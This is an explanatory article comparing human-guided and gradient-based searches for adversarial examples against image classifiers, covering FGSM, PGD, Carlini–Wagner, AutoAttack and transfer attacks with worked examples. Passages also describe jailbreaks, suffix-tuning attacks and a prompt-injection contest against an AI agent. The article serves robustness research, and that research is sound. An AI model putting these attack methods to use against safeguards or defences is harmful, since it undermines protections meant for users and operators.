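# Human-in-the-loop search for adversarial perturbations compared with gradient-based attacks

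## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how can a person take part in the search for one?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err where a person would not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case. An image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but after someone adds a faint pattern to the pixels, it labels the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence. The two photographs look alike to a person. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, and the difference between it and the original is the *perturbation*.

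Random damage rarely has this effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, yet 51% were still labelled correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, found by a search aimed at one particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero. An adversarial perturbation therefore has to come from a search, and most searches use the model's *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes when each number in the input rises slightly. A person can't calculate this for every pixel at once, as a computer can, but can judge whether a candidate still shows a panda, or try a change that no formula suggested. In *human-in-the-loop search*, a person proposes, scores or selects candidates while seeing how the model responds.

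People were evading classifiers by hand well before anyone used gradients to do it. Spammers misspelled incriminating words and added innocent ones. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recalls a 2004 experiment in which adding random words got only 0.04% of the modified spam past a filter. Sending 10,000 messages to a single user, with a hidden image that reported which ones arrived, revealed a small set of words that worked. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) also found that feedback helped. Getting half of the blocked spam through took up to 150 added words when the words were educated guesses, but only 30 when they were chosen by testing the filter. Those filters were linear, so they added up a fixed weight for each word, and many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported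 that the most aggressive evasion they could conceive worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), Biggio's group responded by computing the gradient of the classifier's score and following it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) used this method against nonlinear classifiers and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues made the same discovery independently and by accident while studying what image networks had learned. They expected to have to alter the object or its background visibly, but found that almost invisible changes were enough to change the network's classification. They also coined the name "adversarial examples".

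### The model, the loss and the permitted set

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and gives a score to each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. A *loss* L(x, y) is a number that grows as the output for x gets further from the true label y. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise it. If x′ is the altered input, the perturbation is r = x′ − x.

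Without some limit on x′ the exercise is trivial, since anyone can swap the panda for a picture of a gibbon. The rules of an attack therefore define a *permitted set* C(x), all the inputs that the attacker may submit when starting from x. For images it usually holds every picture within a fixed distance of the original whose pixel values stay in their legal range of 0 to 255. The distance is nearly always an *Lp norm*. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, give the four usual ones: L0 counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. Take an image of three grey pixels with values (100, 150, 200) and two ways of altering it:

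| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, +4, −4) | 3 | 12 | 6.9 | 4 |
| (0, +10, 0) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If no pixel may change by more than 4, only the perturbation that changes all three pixels is allowed. If the changes may add up to no more than 11, only the one that changes the middle pixel is allowed. Which perturbation counts as small therefore depends on the norm, and all four norms are stand-ins for a measurement of what people notice.

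*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines robustness through the worst case over this set:

δ\*(x) = the maximum, over all x̃ in C(x), of d(f(x), f(x̃)),

where d measures how far the output has moved. Nobody can usually compute this maximum. With pixel changes limited to whole numbers up to 4, the three-pixel image has 9³ = 729 permitted versions, and a computer could test them all. A handwritten digit from MNIST, the standard test collection, has 784 pixels and up to 9⁷⁸⁴ permitted versions, a number with 749 digits. An attack tries some of them and so supplies a lower bound: the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found. This applies to a person's attack as much as to a program's. If a person finds a failure inside C(x) where a gradient attack had reported none, the gradient attack missed something.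 If the person's input lies outside C(x), the result has no bearing on how well the gradient attack searched.

Attackers also differ in what they try to optimise. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and looked for the most confident error within it, because a defender can undo an error that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be perturbed as little as possible. For security tests, they prefer to look for the most confident error at increasingly large distance limits. If a person and a program pursue these different aims, their results may not be directly comparable even when both succeed.

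### Access, counting and validity

An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with *black-box* access sees only outputs, and the kind of output matters a great deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who receive the model's numerical scores from those who receive only the final answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Such an attacker may still get a gradient by training a substitute model and attacking it, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013.

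Each run of the target model on one candidate is a *query*, and people and programs differ most plainly in how many queries they make. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known automated attack on language models that tunes a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 500 steps of 512 queries each. That is 256,000 queries in all, more candidates than any person would type.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted cases in which the attack makes the model fail, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case. Suppose an attacker gets 50 tries at each of 100 images, and 450 of the 5,000 submissions work, with at least one success on 90 of the images. The success rate is 90% per image and 9% per submission. With human attackers, the rate can also be for a typical participant or for the whole group, where a case counts as a success if anyone succeeds.

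A successful perturbation must also be *valid*, that is, it must preserve the input's true label or meaning, so that the model's new answer is wrong. In images, small limits on pixel changes exist largely to guarantee this without a person checking. In text, even a one-word change can reverse the meaning, so a person has to read the result. For example, if someone deletes "not" from a film review and a classifier switches from negative to positive, the classifier is probably right.

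### One attack, step by step

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker *proposes* one or more candidates, *scores* them, *selects* the most promising and *updates* the starting point or the method before the next round. Their loop covers gradient attacks, two other kinds of automated attack and attacks by humans. It fits image attacks just as well.

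Take the three-pixel image again and give it to a toy classifier that computes

s = p₁ − 2p₂ + 0.5p₃ + 110

from the pixel values p₁, p₂ and p₃, and answers "seven" when s is above zero and "one" otherwise. For (100, 150, 200) the score is 10, so the answer is "seven", which we take to be correct. The attacker may move each pixel by at most 4.

A person with black-box access, who can see s but not the formula, might go about it like this:

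1. Propose: darken the first pixel by 4, or brighten the second by 4, or darken the third by 4.
2. Score: three queries return 6, 2 and 8.
3. Select: keep the brighter second pixel, which brought s closest to zero.
4. Update: start the next round from (100, 154, 200).

In the second round the person also darkens the first pixel. The score s falls to −2 and the classifier outputs "one". The search took only four queries partly by luck, because brightening the first pixel would have raised s to 14 and wasted a query.

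A gradient attack calculates which way to move each pixel, so it needs only one proposal. The gradient of s is (1, −2, 0.5), which an attacker with the weights can read from the formula. To lower s, the program moves every pixel by its full allowance in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry. This gives the change (−4, +4, −4) and a score of −4. This single step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It saves few proposals on three pixels, but on 784 pixels a person has hundreds of directions to try, while the program still chooses them all with one gradient calculation.

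In the toy case, the change (0, +10, 0) also fools the classifier, with a score of −10, but it exceeds the limit of 4, so an attack that stays within the limit will never submit it. If the classifier returned only its label, the person would see "seven" for all three of their first candidates and would have to rank them by some other means.

### Judge, editor and designer

Salamati and colleagues gave people that ranking job. A program generates a batch of altered images, a person picks the ones that look closest to the original, and the program shifts its next batch towards those picks. This suits people because they are better at stating a preference between pictures than at putting a number on a difference. It also brings in information that a gradient attack cannot use directly, because a person's preference cannot be differentiated.

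An *editor of inputs* makes the changes by hand. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants typed and submitted one text at a time, then watched the reasoning and actions of an AI agent that read it. An automatic check told them whether the attack had worked. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so participants went back and shortened their best text. The person proposes, selects and updates the candidates, and a program scores them. An editor can use anything people know about language or the task, but every candidate takes human effort.

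The third role is *designer of the attack program*. A person designs every gradient attack, choosing the loss and the step size, and may also have to replace a part of the defence that blocks useful gradients. Nasr and colleagues write that the best way to break most defences of image classifiers was for a human to write some code and run it. Designing the attack takes ingenuity, often aimed at one specific defence. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called *adaptive*. But once the program starts, it proposes and scores every candidate without human help, and it can repeat the attack on thousands of inputs.

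| Step | Gradient attack | Person as judge | Person as editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Program, from the gradient | Program, by trial variation | Person |
| Score | Program, from the loss | Person, by eye | Program or person, from the model's response |
| Select | Program | Person | Person |
| Update | Program | Program | Person |

An experiment can compare searches in which a person proposes or scores individual candidates with searches in which a program does both. "Human against gradient" describes this comparison only loosely, because people are involved on both sides. If a designer studies a defence for a week and then runs an attack overnight, the attack belongs with the gradient attacks, even if it succeeded because of that study.

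### Changing a given input or writing a new one

The panda attack alters somebody else's photograph, but many of the best-known human successes do not start from a given input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts the possible rules for an attacker into five sets. In two of them, the attacker receives a starting input and must alter it, either so slightly that no human could detect the change or in any way that preserves the content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright detector follows the content-preserving rule, because viewers will tolerate cropping and odd borders as long as they can watch the fight. In the other three sets, the attacker builds an input from scratch. It may have to look unsuspicious to a human, it may have to carry some required content (malware must still do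 its damage), or it may face no constraint.

An *unrestricted adversarial input* is one that an attacker writes or builds freely. It has no original, so it has no perturbation and no Lp norm. Most *jailbreaks*, texts that get a language model past its safeguards, are of this kind. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the rules for attackers differ between image classifiers and language models. Whether an image label is wrong depends on the image, so researchers had to keep the altered image close to the original to ensure that the true label stayed the same. Harmful output from a language model is a failure whatever the input was, so researchers have almost always let the attacker write anything.

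The same paper reports that automated attacks outperformed people on images and consistently found the worst cases, while the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. Human creativity may partly explain the difference, but the task also changed in three ways at about the same time. Small changes to pixels were replaced by free text, continuous inputs by discrete ones, and a clear loss by a notion of harm that no formula captures. A person who invents a whole conversation is searching a larger set than a program that tunes a 20-token suffix, and the person's win could come from that larger set as easily as from better search.

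## Why do gradient methods dominate the construction of adversarial examples?

Gradient attacks became the dominant way to construct adversarial images mainly because they cause many errors for little computation. Researchers also needed attacks that they could run many thousands of times, in both training and testing, and that gave comparable scores in different laboratories.

### The best single step

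Very close to a given image, the loss changes almost in a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, with one entry for each of the d input values. Then for a small perturbation r,

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_d r_d.

Suppose that no value may move by more than ε. The terms of the sum do not affect one another, so the attacker can choose each rᵢ separately. The largest possible value of gᵢrᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, and the attacker gets it by moving the value up by ε where gᵢ is positive and down by ε where gᵢ is negative. Doing this everywhere gives the FGSM formula,

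x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where ∇L is another way of writing g. The approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|, and no other perturbation within the limit can raise it further. A pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves just as far as one with a large entry, because under an L-infinity limit there is nothing to gain by leaving part of a pixel's allowance unused. Under an L2 limit the best step would follow the gradient itself and change the sensitive pixels most.

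Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image this way, with an ε of 0.007, which for the network they attacked corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. On MNIST digits they allowed a much larger change, 0.25 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, reasoning that people can still read the digits. A simple linear classifier then mislabelled 99.9% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4%, with 97.6% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. These early results showed that an attack needing very little computation could make networks misclassify most images if they had not been trained to resist it, which is much easier than breaking a defence.

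### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the result to the number of inputs. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. With three colour values per pixel it has 150,528 input values. Give every weight a size of 0.001 and let ε be 1/255, one step of brightness. The gradient step shifts the score by

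150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59.

Now move every value by the same 1/255, but toss a coin for each direction. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015.

The gradient step and the random pattern are equally large by every Lp norm, but the gradient step has about 388 (√d) times the effect. To match it, the random pattern would have to be 388 times stronger, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The ratio is smaller for real gradients, whose weights are less even. For the three-pixel classifier in the previous section, it is only about 1.5, which is why a person could keep up with the program.

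*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a 2024 textbook, reverses this calculation to find the change that flips the sign of a linear score but keeps its size. The change per input value is twice the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes. Half that change is enough to reach the decision boundary. In the example above, the sum is about 150, so an image with a score of 0.3 reaches the boundary after a change of 0.002 per value, or half a step of brightness. The textbook also requires the rule that determines the true label to have a larger margin at that image than the classifier has. Otherwise the true label could change along with the classifier's answer, and there would be no error.

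Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network. They trained networks on digits with two versions of noise, both with the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbation. These networks mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so the networks learned very little about those directions.

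### What the gradient costs

Neural networks already have an efficient way to compute gradients, because their developers need one for training. *Backpropagation* works backwards from the loss through the network's layers, reusing intermediate results. One backward pass computes all 150,528 entries of the gradient and takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model once.

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by *finite differences*. The attacker queries the original image, then raises one input value slightly, queries again to measure the change in loss, and repeats this for every value. This takes one query for the original and one for each value, or 150,529 in all. A person who judged one candidate a second would need about 42 hours to estimate a single gradient, and five weeks for an attack of 20 steps. In the linear example, the person would also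 have to notice score differences of about four millionths.

A person attacking by hand would instead try something with a visible meaning, such as covering the panda's ears. But people's knowledge of images concerns objects, shapes and materials, and a change of at most one brightness step per value is too small to alter any of these.

Programs without access to gradients also have better methods than finite differences. *Square Attack* tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help, usually with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. At one query a second, a person would need 83 minutes to make that many queries, and about 19 months without a break to do the same for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. So even when the gradient is hidden, a program can search by trial under a small pixel limit much faster than a person can.

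### Why one step is not enough

FGSM relies on the loss staying nearly linear all the way to the edge of the permitted set. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was roughly true, and blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this view. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the study found significantly more bends in the FGSM direction than in a random direction, even within a small distance of the image. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tracked the score of the wrong label along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be right, since a line with many slight bends may still be fairly straight overall. For an attacker, it matters more that a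 single gradient can be misleading when ε is large or when training has made the loss sharply curved.

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) states the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))),

where α is a step smaller than ε and Π, the *projection*, returns a point to the permitted set. The whole attack runs as follows:

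1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the permitted set.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the legal pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2, and afterwards run the attack again from other random starting points.

An image of two pixels is enough to show the difference. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels, each between −4 and +4, and suppose that the loss, measured from its starting value, is 3u + v − uv. The model errs when this exceeds 10. The gradient is (3 − v, 1 − u). At the start it equals (3, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels by 4. The loss there is 12 + 4 − 16 = 0, exactly where it began. PGD with steps of 2 does better:

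| Step | Gradient | Moves to | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 12 |
| 3 | (3, −3) | (6, −2) | (4, −2) | 18 |
| 4 | (5, −3) | (6, −4) | (4, −4) | 24 |

After the first step, the gradient for the second pixel changes sign, so the attack reverses the direction in which it changes that pixel. It reaches a final loss of 24, the highest in the permitted set. But if PGD starts at (−2, +4), it moves to the corner (−4, +4) and stays there with a loss of 8, and the model's answer is still correct. The attack therefore needs several random starts.

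Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the FGSM step in this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked how far the result can be trusted. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, would find much higher losses than PGD, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. If a person found an error inside the permitted set after a well-run PGD attack had found none, it would probably be at such a point or in a model whose gradients are misleading.

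The same authors measured how many test images their own specially trained networks still labelled correctly under attack, a figure known as *robust accuracy*. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Longer PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

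On the CIFAR-10 network, testing with FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. The error can be much larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD. FGSM can show that a model is fragile, but it is now a weak test on its own because a model that survives it may have no real protection. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD behaves during an attack, also notes that FGSM underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability.

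### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD searches for a high loss within a fixed distance of the original input, rather than for the closest misclassified input, and its effectiveness depends on the loss it maximises. The usual choice was *cross-entropy*, the standard training loss, which penalises a low probability for the true label. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for an attack that aims at a chosen wrong label. Cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had suggested most often, performed worst, producing perturbations about three times as large as those from the best objective.

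*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* traces a weakness in some gradient attacks to the way a network turns its raw scores, or *logits*, into probabilities. Around an unaltered image, the network is so confident that a small change barely affects the probabilities. Near an adversarial example, the probabilities respond strongly, and in one measurement the gradient was about half a million times as steep. An attack that balances the size of the perturbation against the loss therefore cannot find a single weighting that suits both places.

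The Carlini–Wagner attack therefore works on the logits. For a target label t it minimises

‖r‖² + c · f(x + r), with f(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ),

where Z_t is the logit of the target label and Z_other is the highest logit among the other labels. With κ at zero, f is positive as long as another label is ahead of the target, and falls to zero when the target draws level. Raising κ makes the attack continue until the model is confidently wrong. The constant c sets the balance between closeness and success. If it is too small the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large the attack rushes across the decision boundary with a bigger change than it needed. The program searches for a good value by repeatedly trying a higher or lower one.

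Gradient attacks must also keep each pixel within its legal range. Clipping a pixel back to that range can disrupt an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w, and let the optimiser vary w freely.

In their comparison, an attempt counted as a success if the model gave a specific wrong label, chosen at random, however large the change to the image. FGSM succeeded in 42% of attempts on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The new attacks succeeded every time. The repeated version of FGSM also succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with slightly larger perturbations than the new L-infinity attack needed. On ImageNet it succeeded in 99% of attempts, but its average perturbation was 0.01, compared with 0.006 for the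 new attack. Against undefended networks, then, taking many steps accounts for nearly all of the gain in success rate.

The choice of loss mattered much more against a defence. *Defensive distillation* trains a second network on a first network's probabilities, with a setting that makes the final logits very large. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it mitigated FGSM attacks. A month later, Carlini and Wagner broke it with a 100% success rate. The logits had grown roughly a hundredfold, so the computer rounded the probabilities to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient to exactly zero. The earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, although adversarial examples were as close to the images as before.

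Carlini and Wagner tuned the method by trying 20 values of c and taking 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image. None of their attacks took more than a few minutes on any image.

### AutoAttack and the removal of hand tuning

By 2020 most researchers tested defences with PGD, yet many defences still fell soon after publication. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed how people used PGD. Someone had to choose the step size for each new defence, and a poor choice made the defence look strong. The loss was usually cross-entropy, which had the weakness that Carlini and Wagner had described. Most papers also relied on PGD or something weaker, so they had no second method to show when the first had failed.

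*Auto-PGD* adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted set, to explore widely. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point found so far.

They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

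DLR = −(z_true − z_best other) / (z_first − z_third),

where z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the true label has a logit of 10 and the other two labels have 8 and 4. The loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. Multiply all the logits by 100 and the classifier makes the same decisions as before, and this loss is still −1/3. Under cross-entropy, the probability of the true label goes from 88% to a number that a computer cannot tell from 1, and the gradient vanishes.

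*AutoAttack* combines four methods: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, a gradient attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the package without adjustment on 49 defended models. It found a lower robust accuracy than the defenders had reported for every model except one, where the results differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of them.

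Results on two defended CIFAR-10 networks show why a mixture of attacks helps. On the first, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the same algorithm with the new loss reduced it to zero. On the second, FAB had no effect and the better of the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 32.34%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. A search without gradients can therefore outperform gradient-based attacks on images too, especially where a defence has made the gradients useless. Square Attack is also automated, however, and ran thousands of queries per image.

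Before AutoAttack, the result of an evaluation depended partly on the skill and persistence of whoever tuned the attack. Croce and Hein wanted a procedure that gave the same answer whoever ran it, and they recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. They did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack, so someone who studies a particular defence may still design a better one.

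### Attacking a model without its gradients

Attacking a substitute model can work without the target's gradients because adversarial examples *transfer*: a perturbation computed on one model frequently fools another.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation only has to point broadly in the direction that raises the loss and go far enough. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so their harmful directions overlap. When the researchers made adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier, the two models chose the same wrong label in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. For a deliberately different, nonlinear classifier, the figure was 54.3%.

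Attacks transferred from a substitute model are weaker than attacks computed on the target itself, especially when the target is defended. Seven steps of PGD, computed directly on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Perturbations computed on an independently trained copy cut it only to 64.2% when the copy had also been trained to resist attacks, and to 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training. Carlini and Wagner improved transfer by raising κ so that the substitute misclassified their examples with high confidence, and these examples transferred from an undefended network to a distilled one. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, notes that repeating the FGSM step strengthens an attack on the model it was computed for but makes it transfer somewhat less well. Borji also notes that researchers added momentum, which smooths the gradient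 from step to step, mainly to recover the lost transfer.

This affects how to interpret experiments in which people have black-box access. Hiding the target model's weights from both the people and the attack program keeps the program from computing the target's gradient, but the program may still have a perturbation computed on a substitute model, which takes only one query to test. For a fair comparison, researchers have to state whether the program was allowed to use a substitute.

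### Training, benchmarks and current practice

Gradient attacks also became part of how researchers build defences. *Adversarial training* replaces ordinary training images with adversarial ones and keeps the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted r of L(θ, x + r, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. The attack has to start afresh whenever the weights change, since an old perturbation may no longer be harmful. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through them takes 50,000 new adversarial examples. A person who made one a second would need about 14 hours for each pass, and the early examples would be out of date well before the end.

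The first practical version of adversarial training used FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on equal shares of clean and altered digits, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Szegedy and colleagues' earlier method was too slow for this purpose. Since FGSM training can produce networks that resist only FGSM, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. Their approach has held up unusually well. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published CIFAR-10 model, they measured 44.04% robust accuracy, three points below the reported figure. Several later defences that had been reported as better turned out to be worse. According to Borji, adversarial training and its variants are still the most widely used defences.

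*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, made these defences comparable by running AutoAttack on image classifiers under fixed limits. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected its 186 robust models, of which 98 are CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, tested with changes of up to 8/255 per value. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model labels 93.6% of the test images correctly when they are unaltered and 75.28% under attack, so AutoAttack still causes errors on about 18% of them. Like any attack result, 75.28% is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The average model among the 98 labels 87.49% of them correctly, about 12 points fewer than the best ordinary classifier.

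The leaderboard's rules restrict entries to keep out defences that obstruct gradients without making the model more robust. This is sensible, since attacks designed for them usually succeed, but it also means that the most cited scores in the field come from models on which gradient attacks can be expected to work. The maintainers do accept results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated a model's robustness.

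Researchers in 2025 and 2026 relied on the same few attack methods. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that the search has converged, and the diversity of its attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses AutoAttack as the reference for a faster index. It ranks ten RobustBench models by both, and reports a rank correlation of 0.82 and a typical speed-up of about 30 times. Once a score becomes a standard reference, researchers have to report it for every new method. Human attacks are hard to use in such a benchmark because a second group of people might find different errors, and few laboratories could pay people to attack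 10,000 images.

Nasr and colleagues judge that on images, simple algorithms that need little computation, such as PGD, broke defences "far more effectively than any human could". They find this unusual because in most of computer security people discover the best attacks, with software as an aid, except where the task is a plain search, as in guessing passwords. Their judgement draws on a decade of experience, not on a contest in which people and PGD attacked the same images under the same limit. It is still hard to doubt for small pixel changes, because finding them is a plain search that PGD can do with far less effort than a person. They also note that researchers then applied the same approach to language models, where gradient attacks have proved slow and unreliable.

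## What can put a failure beyond a gradient attack's reach?

If a person finds an error near an input where a gradient attack found none, that doesn't prove gradients couldn't have led to it. The attack may have excluded the failure from its search, missed it, or used an objective that didn't score it.

A failure is *excluded* if it lies outside the permitted set, like the change (0, +10, 0) to the three-pixel image when the limit was 4. A failure is *missed* if it lies inside the permitted set and would raise the loss, but the search ended somewhere else. In the two-pixel example, the PGD run from (−2, +4) missed the corner with the highest loss. A failure is *unscored* if no available loss rises when the model fails in that way. For example, if an attack uses a loss that measures only swearing, that loss won't rise when a chatbot gives a cruel but polite reply.

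Each explanation has its own test:

| Kind of failure | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Add the person's kind of change to the permitted set and rerun the same attack | The attack now finds the failure |
| Missed | Restart the gradient search near the person's find, or run a gradient-free search on the same set | Either search finds the failure |
| Unscored | Collect human judgements of outputs, train a scorer to predict them and search with it | The search finds failures that people confirm |

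Widening the set of allowed perturbations can make searching easier in general, so an attack that succeeds after the widening may also have been missing failures in the smaller set. It is best to check first whether the person's input broke the original limits, which takes one measurement. If the attack succeeds when restarted near the person's input, the gradients work in that region and the starting points were at fault. But the restart uses the person's help, so it doesn't show that the program would have got there alone. A gradient-free search that starts from the original input can show that.

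### Failures that the rules exclude

Rotation can easily change an image by more than a gradient attack is usually allowed to. Suppose an image shows a white digit on a black background, with pixel values of 1 and 0. Rotating it by 10 degrees moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels, so some pixels along the edges of the strokes switch between black and white. The largest change to a pixel is close to 1, while a common L-infinity limit for such digits is 0.3. People can still read the digit easily.

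Raising the limit to 1 would admit the rotated digit, but also every other possible image. It makes more sense to add the angle as a new variable:

x′ = R(x, θ) + r,

where R turns the image by θ degrees and r stays within the old limit. A program can then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, or simply try every whole degree from −30 to +30, which takes 61 queries. Somebody had to think of rotation, but after that the search needs no human help. The range of angles needs a limit too, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9.

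Attacks also miss failures that their definition of success excludes. A standard attack looks for inputs on which the model's answer changes when it should not. It therefore never reports *excessive invariance*, in which the model ignores differences that matter to people and keeps the same answer when it should change.

Gradients can find such cases once the attacker reverses the rules. Borji introduced this reversed attack in 2022, and in 2026 tested whether people could still recognise its images. The altered image x′ has to satisfy

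D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y,

so the distance D from the original has a lower limit in place of an upper one, and the model must keep its original, correct answer y. Each step lowers the loss for y. If the step brings the image closer to the original than ε, a projection pushes it back out. On CIFAR-10 the network under attack kept its label for every image, with almost full confidence, while the objects dissolved into coloured noise.

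In a small pilot, five people correctly named what the pictures showed 85% of the time for unaltered images and 8% of the time at the largest distance, where they chose "cannot tell" in 83% of trials. The figures for the largest distance come from only 12 judgements, and the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0 to 25%. Random noise of the same L2 size reduced accuracy to 5%, so making the pictures unrecognisable to people did not require a gradient. The gradient kept the network's answer steady as the pictures became unrecognisable.

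An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against PGD was as vulnerable to the reversed attack as an undefended one, so we can learn little about excessive invariance from a good score against small perturbations.

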